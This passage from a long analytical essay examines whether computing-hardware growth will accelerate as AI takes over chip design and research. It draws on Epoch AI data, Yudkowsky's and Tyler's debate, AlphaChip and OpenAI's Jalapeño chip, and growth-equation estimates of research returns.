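The same arithmetic suggests that sales growth slowed because spending growth slowed. If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year throughout, spending must have grown about fourfold in 2023 and by about 68% a year since, which would explain the whole fall in sales growth from sixfold to 2.5-fold. If spending stopped growing while performance per dollar kept improving at that rate, the doubling time of quarterly sales would rise from 9 months to 21.

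Some estimates count chips instead of dollars. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, from the newsletter Superintelligence, summarizes Epoch AI's study of the largest AI machines. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year and the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold. That leaves a factor of nearly 1.6 for performance per chip, so the two contributed about equally. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* looks at a single quarter. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, and the total computing power shipped doubled. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 72% of the growth in computing power, and more powerful chips account for the rest.

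Splitting growth into the number of chips and the performance of each chip overstates the contribution of better technology, however, because a more powerful chip usually costs more, as the GB300 does compared with the P100. Part of the gain in performance per chip comes from spending more on each one.

Power capacity provides a way to check the split without using prices. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every 7 months, while the record for power capacity has doubled every 10. That is 1.71 doublings of computing a year and 1.2 of power. The difference, 0.51 doublings a year, is the improvement in computing per watt. At that rate, computing per watt doubles in just under two years, which agrees well with the measured trend for individual chips. The other 70% of the growth in computing capacity at the largest data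 centres came from building them bigger.

Companies cannot keep increasing their spending at this pace out of their own earnings. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow, but lenders will want to see returns. Any lower bound on future installed capacity therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much companies will be able to borrow.

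Spending can also push prices up. AI demand roughly doubled memory prices in early 2026, undoing about three years of progress in a few months. The effect on whole machines is smaller. If memory makes up a quarter of a server's cost and doubles in price while everything else stays the same, the server costs 25% more and its performance per dollar falls by 20%. If better chips raise performance per dollar by 49% a year, they would need about seven months to make up the loss.

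Epoch AI's price-performance figure stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out this shock. How much the shock should change a long-range forecast depends on whether new memory factories bring prices back down to the old trend, as a fitted line implies, or prices resume their fall from the new, higher level, as in a random walk.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Much of the dispute over acceleration comes from decisions that aren't visible on a graph. Kurzweil's projection changes its unit at the year 2000. From then on, he counts neural network calculations, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. That factor of 100 equals 6.6 doublings, and he reckons it as about six years of progress, although it comes from the change of unit.

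The opposite choice can hide progress that matters to users. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, got the 4.6-fold growth in the table by counting how much work AI agents could do on the chips. Counting 8-bit arithmetic gives only 2.6-fold growth, largely because it misses how well newer chips suit agents' work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) remark in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in running AI models can be much larger than raw arithmetic speed suggests. A forecaster who switched in 2025 from counting 8-bit arithmetic to counting agents' work would see a sudden acceleration.

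The choice of start date also changes the estimated doubling time. Quarterly sales of AI computing power double every nine months when measured from the start of 2024, but about every seven months when measured from the start of 2023, because the longer period includes the rush for the H100. The method matters even over a fixed period. Comparing performance per dollar in only the first and last of Epoch AI's twelve quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, while fitting a line through all twelve gives 49%.

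A chip's date depends on whether it is based on launch or sales. Tuomi points out that the 16-kilobit generation of memory chips could be dated to 1976, when the chips became available, or to 1983, based on the volume shipped. A graph that dates an old chip by its peak sales and a new one by its launch shortens the time between them and makes progress look faster, while doing the reverse makes progress look slower.

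A new number format can make the doubling time appear to shorten or lengthen even when the underlying trend is constant. Suppose that 16-bit operations per dollar double every two years for eight years, and that at some point manufacturers add 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on the same chip. Counting only 16-bit operations gives a constant doubling time. Counting operations in the fastest available format adds one extra doubling when 8-bit arithmetic arrives. If that happens in the fourth year, the doubling time is 16 months in the first half of the period and 24 months in the second, so growth appears to slow. If it happens in the fifth year, the order reverses and growth appears to accelerate.

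Epoch AI's price-performance data avoid this jump because they weight each operation by its length in bits. This keeps the series consistent but understates progress for buyers whose AI models work just as well with 8-bit numbers, because those buyers get twice as much useful work for the same money.

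## Whether the trend already contains the feedback

The engineers who produced past hardware growth were already using computers, whichever measure of growth a forecaster picks. If faster machines helped them develop still faster ones, that help is already part of the historical rate, and a forecaster who extends the rate and then adds extra growth for feedback may be counting it twice. William Kitchen raised this point on the Extropians list in 1996. Its most persistent advocate has been Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Yudkowsky's posts.

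### Tyler's objection

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described Tyler as repeatedly insisting that Moore's law is "already recursive" because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied in the comments that he had never used those words but would happily defend the idea. He agreed that human brains have hardly changed genetically, but argued that the culture and machinery around them have changed, and that these make the difference between mud huts and skyscrapers. He thought computing progresses steadily because each generation of tools helps people make the next.

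Tyler returned to the subject in 2013, after Yudkowsky again assumed that researchers working at a constant speed double computing power every 18 months. Another reader pointed out that those researchers used the best computers of their day, and Tyler called leaving this out the most glaring problem with Yudkowsky's argument. He also accepted a third reader's summary of his position, which was that the extrapolated rate already includes the feedback between faster computers and more productive engineers, so there is no reason to expect growth above that rate. But when a critic asked him to express this as a change to one of the growth models, he answered only with general remarks about cultural evolution.

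The change is easy to write down. As before, let each doubling of computing power take k times as much work as the last. From one doubling to the next, the number of engineers grows by a factor n, and better tools multiply each engineer's output by a factor m. Each doubling then takes

k / (n × m)

times as long as the last. The doubling time stays constant when n × m equals k. With k = 1.5, for example, the trend is a straight line if n = 1.5 and m = 1, and it is the same straight line if n = 1.2 and m = 1.25. In the case where m = 1, better tools have contributed nothing, and any help from AI would come on top of the trend. Where m = 1.25, extending the trend already assumes that tools will go on improving as they have.

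If k and n stay the same, growth exceeds the trend only if m rises above its past value. Tyler's objection therefore doesn't rule out acceleration, but it does mean that the existence of feedback isn't enough to make the trend a lower bound. Growth could also fall below the trend if tools improve more slowly than they did, because m would drop and each doubling would take longer.

### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

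Yudkowsky answered that "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers". A faster workstation doesn't make an engineer think faster, but a faster chip does if the engineer is running on it, as in his subjective-time derivation. In the notation above, m becomes 2.

Yudkowsky developed the reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starting from a conversation with Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had a chart that extended the historical trend until a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand brains, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers into a period when machines had a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going, and suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the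 machines became better at improving them.

Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would experience as much time in about 21 hours as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. He asked whether they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of hardware. He did not trust the calculation in which computing power reaches infinity after 36 months, but he expected "a new Moore's Law bounded far below by the previous one", which treats the past trend as a lower bound.

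He also argued against Kurzweil's matching rates. If chips got harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, he wrote, human engineers should have managed only slower-than-exponential growth, which is not what happened. He thought it would be too convenient for the difficulty to jump just as AI took over the research.

This argument works if human effort was constant, but the paper gives reasons to think it was not. It notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours in successive generations, and a footnote adds that human engineers need computer assistance to design a chip of two billion transistors. Both n and m were therefore above 1, and their product could have kept growth exponential while difficulty rose steeply. If k = 2, a workforce and tools whose combined effect doubled with each doubling of computing power would have produced the historical exponential trend.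 A fixed number of researchers running on the chips would then only match that trend. Whether k is below 2 depends on the returns to research.

In another footnote, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending so that progress matched what the industry expected from Moore's law. If so, better tools would have let the company hire fewer people, and the doubling time would have stayed the same however much the tools helped. This possibility makes the historical record harder to interpret.

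### Machines from ten years earlier or later

In 2008, Yudkowsky used a thought experiment, rather than the historical record, to isolate the effect of engineers' tools. He imagined restricting Intel's engineers to computers like those available in 1998, or giving them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could use them but not copy them. He guessed that the doubling time would change little, from 18 months to something like 19 with the old machines or 17 with the new ones. As far as he knew, Intel spent far less on computing than on salaries and factories, and computing was not what held its research back.

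Suppose that computing speed limits a fixed share s of development time and that the rest takes as long as before. With machines f times as fast, a doubling that used to take 18 months takes

18 × (1 − s + s/f) months.

With an 18-month doubling time, machines become about 100 times faster in ten years. For that speedup (f = 100) to cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17, s must be about 5.6%, or roughly one month of waiting for computers. With machines 100 times slower (f = 0.01), that wait would grow to 101 months and the doubling time to 118 months, almost ten years.

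| Share of time limited by computing | Doubling time with machines 100 times faster | Doubling time with machines 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 months | 3 years |
| 5.6% | 17 months | 9.8 years |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 76 years |
| 91% | 1.8 months | 137 years |

Yudkowsky's two guesses are therefore consistent only if Intel buys more of the old machines. When a commenter called GenericThinker objected that nobody could simulate one of Intel's new research chips on 1998 hardware, Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, and that the cost, though higher, would still be an insignificant part of its income. At a share of 5.6%, keeping the doubling time to 19 months would take about 50 times as many machines, if the work divided perfectly among them. A company that spends 0.1% of its income on design computers could afford that, since the bill would rise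 to 5%, but for one that spends 1%, the bill would rise to half of its income.

The table is asymmetric because faster computers can remove only the time spent waiting for them. At a share of 5.6%, even infinitely fast computers would leave 17 months of other work, whereas there is no limit to how long a slow computer can take. Computers could therefore have been essential to the trend without being able to speed it up much.

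The effect is clearer if computers stop improving instead of jumping backwards. Suppose that each generation of chips takes twice as much computation to design as the last, but the engineers have to keep the machines they started with. The one month of computing becomes two months, then four, then eight, so successive doublings take 18, 19, 21, 25, 33 and 49 months. In the actual history, their machines improved about as fast as the work grew, so the waiting time and therefore the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

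Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, described much the same pattern in the comments. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, and the extra complexity had used up the extra computing power. But he thought Yudkowsky had badly underestimated computing's share of the work. Engineers find the slowest paths through a chip by simulating its physics, and better simulations let them leave less safety margin. Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. He also doubted that Intel could make up for slow processors by buying more of them, because few people could write software that ran well on large clusters. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily the work depended on physical simulation.

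Tyler objected that the experiment underestimates how much feedback the trend contains, because it changes only the machines on the engineers' desks. Intel's chips also help the people who write its design software, build its other equipment and put useful information on the internet.

The stall in clock speeds in the mid-2000s was a partial test of this feedback. Yudkowsky asked Jed whether chip progress would slow for lack of faster processors. Jed expected Intel to keep most of the benefit for another ten years by dividing its simulations among many cores. Another commenter was suspicious of this answer, because parallel software would have to improve at just the right pace to keep the trend going. Transistor density did keep doubling, so progress evidently did not depend closely on the speed of a single processor. It may still have depended on cheap computing, because the cost of computation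 kept falling.

### AI on the design team

An engineer's work moves onto chips, in Yudkowsky's sense, when software takes over tasks that used to need a person's thinking. Chip designers choose an architecture, describe the circuits in code, check that the circuits give the right results, place and wire the components, and send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out. AI now does some of the work at each stage.

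The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put the large blocks of a circuit. It places them one at a time on a grid and learns by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. Mirhoseini (2021) reported that it produced a usable floorplan in under six hours, a task that takes experts months. Google has used it in three generations of its AI chip, the TPU. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, it placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than in the human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks in the later Trillium, with wires 6.2% shorter. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls these layouts "superhuman".

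Outside researchers have not been able to confirm that. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compared AlphaChip with other methods on public test circuits, using commercial software to complete each layout and measure the resulting chip's power, speed and area. One of these methods was simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes to a layout and accepts fewer bad ones over time. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better than the latest AlphaChip, while using far less computing. As of November 2025, Google had not fully released the data and code behind the original result.

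AlphaChip's creators had criticized an earlier version of this study for not first training the program on other chips, using too little computing power, and testing on outdated technology. Cheng and colleagues responded by starting from Google's pre-trained model, doubling the training, and adding more modern circuits, and they reached the same conclusion. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), AlphaChip's creators also point out that Google cares far more about the efficiency of its TPUs than about a research paper. They write that Google's TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the team's metrics.

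Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they are adequate for production, but not that they beat the best alternative software. The comparison with other software is the one that matters for the trend, because engineers have used automated placement for decades and the historical growth rate already includes its benefits. If AlphaChip is no better than simulated annealing, it adds nothing to m.

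AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses a language model to write and revise programs and keeps the versions that score best. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the next generation of TPUs, and that the system is now a regular tool for optimizing TPU designs. It also found a better policy for managing a chip's fast memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The company doesn't report how much the new circuit saves, so its effect on the trend is unknown.

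### Nine months to tape-out

The most detailed case from 2026 is Jalapeño, a chip for running language models that OpenAI designed with Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. It credited its own AI models, Broadcom's experience, and close cooperation between its software and hardware teams. According to Tom's Hardware (*Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*), designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, and Broadcom saves time by reusing circuits from its other customers' chips.

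The development time of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip depends on the starting point. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the nine months run from the first circuit descriptions, and the architectural concept dates from late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. They expect production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), Google's first TPU took only 15 months to design, verify, build and deploy without help from language models, although it was a much simpler chip.

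| Chip | Period counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First TPU | design to use in data centres | 15 months |
| Typical custom chip | design from scratch | 18–24 months |
| Jalapeño | first circuit descriptions to tape-out | 9 months |
| Jalapeño | first hiring to tape-out | about 16 months |
| Jalapeño | first hiring to bulk of production | about 3.5 years |

If the stage that took nine months had taken 18, the whole path to large-scale production would have taken about four and a quarter years instead of three and a half. Halving that stage therefore shortens the whole path by less than a fifth, and AI accounts for only part of that reduction.

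According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers also found that using AI in the design made the circuits for matrix arithmetic 10% smaller and another group of arithmetic circuits 8% smaller. A 10% reduction makes room for 11% more circuits in the same area. Even if the whole chip's circuits shrank by 10%, the gain would equal less than four months of progress at a two-year doubling time.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems when each ran at its peak output. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. They found that the two produce about the same output per dollar, although Rubin used a software technique to cut its costs and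 Jalapeño did not. This evidence suggests that AI-assisted design has helped a newcomer reach the frontier, but it does not yet show that the frontier is moving faster.

The way the engineers worked may matter more than these figures. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, describing how they start hundreds of AI agents that work overnight on verification, timing and area, reading the logs and adjusting the tools. Engineers used to read the logs and adjust the tools themselves, and moving that work to computers raises s in the fixed-share model. If agents took over the work in half of the 17 months that computers could not previously shorten, and at first worked no faster than the engineers, s would rise from 5.6% to about 53%. Machines 100 times faster would then cut the 18 months to under nine instead of to 17. The historical trend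 does not include feedback that strong.

Startups have gone further by using AI to design entire processors, but their results so far are more preliminary. Architect Labs says its AI system produced the circuits, tests and software for an AI accelerator in under two weeks. The design is still a prototype running on an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire to imitate other chips (Peddie, 2026, *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*). Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports on an AI-designed processor called Frostbite with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. That figure comes from tests done before anyone had manufactured the chip, and it falls to 3.83 on the workloads that AI had not tuned. The conventional core was also a simple one that executes instructions strictly in order.

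### Designing a chip and developing a process

Chip designers decide how to arrange transistors, but they depend on factories developed by process engineers, who work out how to make transistors smaller and cheaper. Jed assumed that more computing power would not speed up process development at all, because that work requires so much physical experimentation. He called this assumption very conservative, but noted that the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, however quickly engineers can design it.

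There is much less evidence of AI speeding up manufacturing. In one case, Google DeepMind reports that the semiconductor company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster. This lets engineers try more ideas on a computer, but they still have to make and test wafers.

AI-assisted design will therefore probably add little to growth in transistor density, but it is more likely to speed up growth in price-performance. Epoch AI measured price-performance growth of 49% a year. Suppose that cheaper transistors contribute 7% a year and better design contributes the rest, which is about 39% because the two rates multiply. If AI doubled the pace of design improvements, price-performance would more than double every year, whereas doubling the pace of process improvements would raise growth only to about 59%. But design improvements on a given process eventually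 run out, and faster design would use them up sooner.

### What stronger feedback would look like

A shorter doubling time would not by itself show that feedback has strengthened, because companies could have achieved it by hiring more engineers or spending more on research. Better evidence would be a lasting increase in how much progress a given research effort produces, beyond what past improvements in tools would explain.

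According to Jed, chip design cycles used to stay about the same length as chips became more complex. If they now kept getting shorter from one generation to the next, with similar teams and designs at least as ambitious, that would be one sign that m had risen. Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster than its first. The comparison should cover the time from concept to volume production, and even then a single faster cycle could simply reflect reused circuits and a more experienced team.

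A moderate change in the growth rate would take many years to detect in the trend. If yearly growth is as volatile as transistor costs, the average yearly growth in natural log units over y years has a standard error of 0.24/√y. A fall in the doubling time from 24 months to 12 would amount to two standard errors after about two years, but a fall from 24 months to 18 would take about 17 years to reach that threshold.

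Chip companies could find out much sooner by running a version of Yudkowsky's experiment. They could give some design teams the newest AI models and others models from a year earlier, assign all the teams similar blocks of a chip, and compare the speed and quality of their work. A large gap that persisted as the models improved would show that design now depends on AI much more than Yudkowsky thought it depended on computers in 2008. To show the same for transistor density, the companies would have to repeat the experiment with the engineers who develop the manufacturing process.

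## Whether returns to chip research outrun its rising difficulty

Better tools shorten the doubling time only if they raise researchers' output faster than chip research gets harder. In 1998 Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the growing number of hardware researchers. Economists have since published such figures, which forecasters can use to estimate how steeply the difficulty rises.

### Eighteen times the research effort

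In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth of transistor density with the amount of research behind it. They added up the research and development spending of Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other makers of chips and chip-making equipment. For companies that also did research in other fields, they based the amount they counted on the share of patents concerning semiconductors. They then divided each year's total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of such workers the money could have hired, so that a pay rise would not look like extra research.

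Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on this measure rose more than 18-fold, or about 7% a year, while density doubled roughly every two years. Bloom and his co-authors give density growth as 35% a year, a continuously compounded rate equal to a 41% increase each year. They define research productivity as this growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. The growth rate stayed the same while the number of researchers doubled every ten years, so productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

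The number of researchers grew to about 18 times its starting level, so Yudkowsky's "constant, unenhanced minds" were unenhanced but not constant. A floor argument that assumes a fixed group of researchers doubled computing power every two years therefore starts from a false premise.

The blog Nintil criticized the measure, pointing out that Intel dominates the spending, followed by the equipment makers combined and then by companies such as Qualcomm, Analog Devices and Broadcom. It questioned whether a chip designer like Broadcom belongs in the same total as a manufacturer like TSMC. It also suggested that some companies may have become worse at research, so ideas may not have become harder to find.

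Both points could change the estimate substantially. Each doubling of research effort produced seven doublings of density if the research that mattered for density grew by 5% a year, and three and a half if it grew by 10%. But the feedback argument fails only if effort had to grow as fast as density. Density rose about three million-fold over those 43 years, and no plausible recount of the companies would raise the 18-fold growth in effort to match.

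Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, objected to the word "harder". It called exponential growth an odd choice for the normal case, because the latest doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as a doubling in the early 1970s did. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. The objection is fair as a point about wording, but it doesn't affect the forecast, because extending Moore's law depends on how much research the next doubling will take, and it will take more than the last one did.

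### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this relationship with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, such as transistor density, and L is research effort. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many people working at the same time make twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a given research team would achieve the same percentage growth however advanced the technology was. Solomonoff assumed β = 0 and λ = 1.

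Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ L^λ A^(−β).

For g to stay constant, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the rise in A^β. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of effort must equal β times the growth of technology. The returns to research are therefore

r = (growth of A) / (growth of L) = λ/β = 35% / 7% = 5.

Each doubling of research effort has come with about five doublings of density. Because effort grew at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubled about as often as yearly effort, so r also describes the effect of doubling cumulative effort. The historical record gives only the ratio of λ to β, so values of 1 and 0.2 fit it as well as 0.5 and 0.1.

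The result gives a value for k, the factor by which the research needed rises with each doubling. With λ = 1, k = 2^(1/r) = 2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15, so each doubling of density has taken about 15% more research than the one before. The earlier condition for acceleration, k < 2, is equivalent to r > 1.

The equation also shows how much the trend depended on hiring. If L stays constant and A starts at 1, integrating gives

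A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β),

where g is the initial growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, keeping the 1971 workforce until 2014 would have raised density about 1,000-fold instead of three million-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that difficulty could not have risen fast enough to prevent an explosion, but he did not account for this growth in the workforce. His conclusion still holds after this correction, provided that r is about 5, because a k of 1.15 is far below 2.

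### How firm is the figure of five?

Research effort doubled about every ten years, so r is ten years divided by the doubling time of whichever hardware trend one uses. The table applies that effort growth to several trends, although Bloom's series ends in 2014 and no one in these sources has measured whether that rate continued.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 5 |
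| Transistor density, two decades after 2000 | 2.5 years | 4 |
| Price-performance of AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 21 months | 6 |
| Logic density, TSMC's 2-nanometre generation to its planned successor | about 10 years | 1 |

The figure for TSMC's logic density is the most worrying, because at r = 1 the feedback only just keeps pace with the difficulty, but it is also the least reliable. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives λ/β only while growth is steady, and logic density has been slowing. Price-performance has grown faster than density ever did, partly because designers found gains that smaller transistors no longer provided. The case for a high r is stronger for useful computing per dollar than for transistor size.

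A more serious problem is that the denominator counts research spending but not improvements in the engineers' tools, which ran on the improving chips. In the notation used for Tyler's objection, the workforce grew by a factor n of about 1.15 with each doubling of density, and k equals n × m, where m is the gain from better tools. If m was 1, r was 5. If m was 1.25, k was about 1.44 and r was only about 1.9. An m of about 1.75 would bring r down to 1.

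Automated researchers on a fixed budget would not keep getting that help. When computing power per dollar doubles, twice as many of them can run, but they share only twice as much computing power, so each gets no more simulation time than before. Growth in the number of researchers alone then has to offset the rise in difficulty. Nobody has measured m over the history of the industry, but Jed's account of chip design at Intel suggests it was well above 1 for at least part of the work.

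### Two forecasts from the same numbers

Whether an r of 5 is favorable or unfavorable for the trend depends on who does the research in future. The table starts from a two-year doubling time and assumes λ = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Research effort from now on | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 14-fold | 77-fold |
| doubles every 20 years | 20-fold | 240-fold |
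| doubles every 10 years, as before | 32-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| grows in proportion to computing power | infinite after 3.6 years | – |

If companies stop increasing their research effort, chips will fall to less than half the trend level within ten years and to about a thirteenth of it within twenty, even if they hit no new physical barrier. Keeping the old pace would take four times today's research effort after twenty years and sixteen times after forty. A forecaster who uses the extended trend as a central estimate is therefore also predicting that someone will pay for the extra researchers or that machines will replace them.

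The bottom row comes from letting computers do the research. If the budget for running them is fixed, effort is proportional to A, and replacing L with A in the growth equation gives

dA/dt = δ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth accelerates when the exponent is above 1, which requires λ > β and so r > 1. At r = 1 computing continues along the old trend, and below 1 its growth slows. As in Moravec's equations, any exponent above 1 makes computing reach infinity at a finite date.

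Lowering λ with r held fixed makes both forecasts less extreme. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, constant effort gives a 20-fold gain in ten years instead of 14-fold, and the infinity point is 7.2 years away instead of 3.6. This penalty for duplicated work applies to Solomonoff's extra researchers but not to Yudkowsky's faster ones, for whom the returns are 1/β, or 10 here instead of 5.

The transition from human to machine research is likely to be gradual, and during it the trend could survive without growth speeding up. If the human workforce stopped growing today and AI's contribution, starting at 5% of the humans', doubled every two years with the price-performance of chips, then for about eight years total research effort would grow more slowly than the old trend requires. Progress would slow mildly while AI steadily took over the work. Hardware would be 13 times better after eight years instead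 of 16, and would return to the old trend line only after about eleven years.

### Forethought's adjustments

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a rough estimate of r for a future in which AI does all the thinking. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, they start from an r of about 5 for computing per dollar, counting every input to hardware research. They then adjust it several times.

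Only part of the spending pays for thinking. If people's cognitive work makes up 60% of the inputs, doubling that work alone yields 0.6 × 5, or about 3, doublings of chip technology. Companies can use better chips both to run more copies of an AI researcher and to train a more capable model, which gets more research out of the same amount of computing. The three researchers estimate that training more capable models roughly doubles r, to about 6. They then cut it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries are already gone, and allow for a further cut because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

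They put the chance that chip technology alone would drive accelerating progress at "very roughly" 65%, once AI has automated all the cognitive work. This estimate excludes regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance is lower. For AI software they estimate about 50%, because its r is around 1. Most discussion of explosive growth concerns software, even though chip research has returned far more per unit of effort. Results from chip research do take longer to come into use.

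The argument still holds without its most speculative adjustment, the gain from training better models, because 5 × 0.6 × 2/3 leaves r at 2. For r to fall to 1, thinking would have to account for only 30% of the inputs. The earlier correction for tools, which replaces the starting r of 5 with 1.9, would lower the result to about 0.8 without the training gain, or about 1.5 with it.

By the earlier calculation, the trend line is a 10th-percentile floor only if feedback has an 80% chance of arriving in time. If the chance is 65%, growth would fall below the trend in half of the remaining 35% of cases, which puts the line at about the 18th percentile. The 65% figure assumes that AI takes over all chip research immediately and that no human obstacle gets in the way. If full automation has only an even chance of coming early enough to matter, the line moves to the 34th percentile. These numbers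 slightly understate the case for treating the trend as a floor, because automation could also bring a large initial jump in research effort that keeps growth above the trend for a while, even with r below 1.

### Experiments, equipment and capital

Multiplying 5 by 0.6 assumes that extra thinking can keep substituting for other research inputs, such as experiments, without limit. For example, if AI supplies 100 times as much cognitive work while laboratories and test equipment stay the same, the multiplication implies that total research input rises by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16.

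Economists often consider a less generous formula, in which the inputs are harder to exchange for one another:

input = 1 / (0.6/thinking + 0.4/equipment).

When thinking and equipment are both at their present level of 1, a small increase in thinking has the same effect as under the other formula. But 100 times as much thinking raises total input only 2.5-fold, and even an unlimited amount could not raise it further, because equipment becomes the bottleneck. The past record is weak evidence for choosing between the two formulas, because companies expanded their staff and their laboratories together.

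Simulation can replace many experiments in chip design, which favours the more generous formula. The assumption is weaker for manufacturing processes, which depend on physical experiments. So r could be high for design and low for density.

The capital needed to make chips raises a similar difficulty. Bloom's measure covers research spending but leaves out the cost of building factories, which also rose over the same decades. If cheap chips need increasingly expensive factories as well as new ideas, crediting the whole gain to research overestimates the returns to research. Forethought addresses this with a separate feedback loop in which robots build the factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many more, and any improvement in the robots pushes the returns above 1. Davidson and his co-authors give this loop about an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, but it requires machines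 that can do all the physical work, from mining to running the plant.

### Beyond the range of the data

The research effort behind Moore's law doubled only about four times between 1971 and 2014. An automated workforce might grow by more than that in a few years, and there is no record of how chip research responds to such rapid growth. A twentyfold increase over decades gives people time to train and build on each other's results, whereas the same increase in a single year could lead to much duplicated work.

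The value of r also cannot stay constant all the way to a limit. Conventional chips may have room for about a 100-fold gain in energy efficiency. At r = 4, cumulative research would use up that room by growing to a little over three times its present total. Unless researchers found a new kind of chip, returns would have to fall steeply well before the total grew much beyond that. Davidson and colleagues accept that accelerating growth is always the early part of an S-curve.

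*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for Forethought in 2026, makes the problem more general. Whether growth runs away depends on the returns at every future level of technology, so measurements over a finite stretch can neither confirm nor rule it out. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for runaway growth, but weaker evidence than it appears. Ord recommends also tracking how the returns are changing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work measuring returns when growth is not steady and extending its model to a separate hardware sector.

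### Research that speeds up other research

The estimates so far treat chip research as a separate feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which discoveries in one field raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better software could speed up chip design, and better chips could then provide more computing for software research. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive when the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

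This makes an industry's own r a weaker guide to whether its trend will continue. Chip research could accelerate even with an r somewhat below 1 if it got enough help from elsewhere. In a simulation that Halperin and his co-authors based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough.

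That condition is the easiest for critics to challenge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, from capability, the share of tasks it can do at all.

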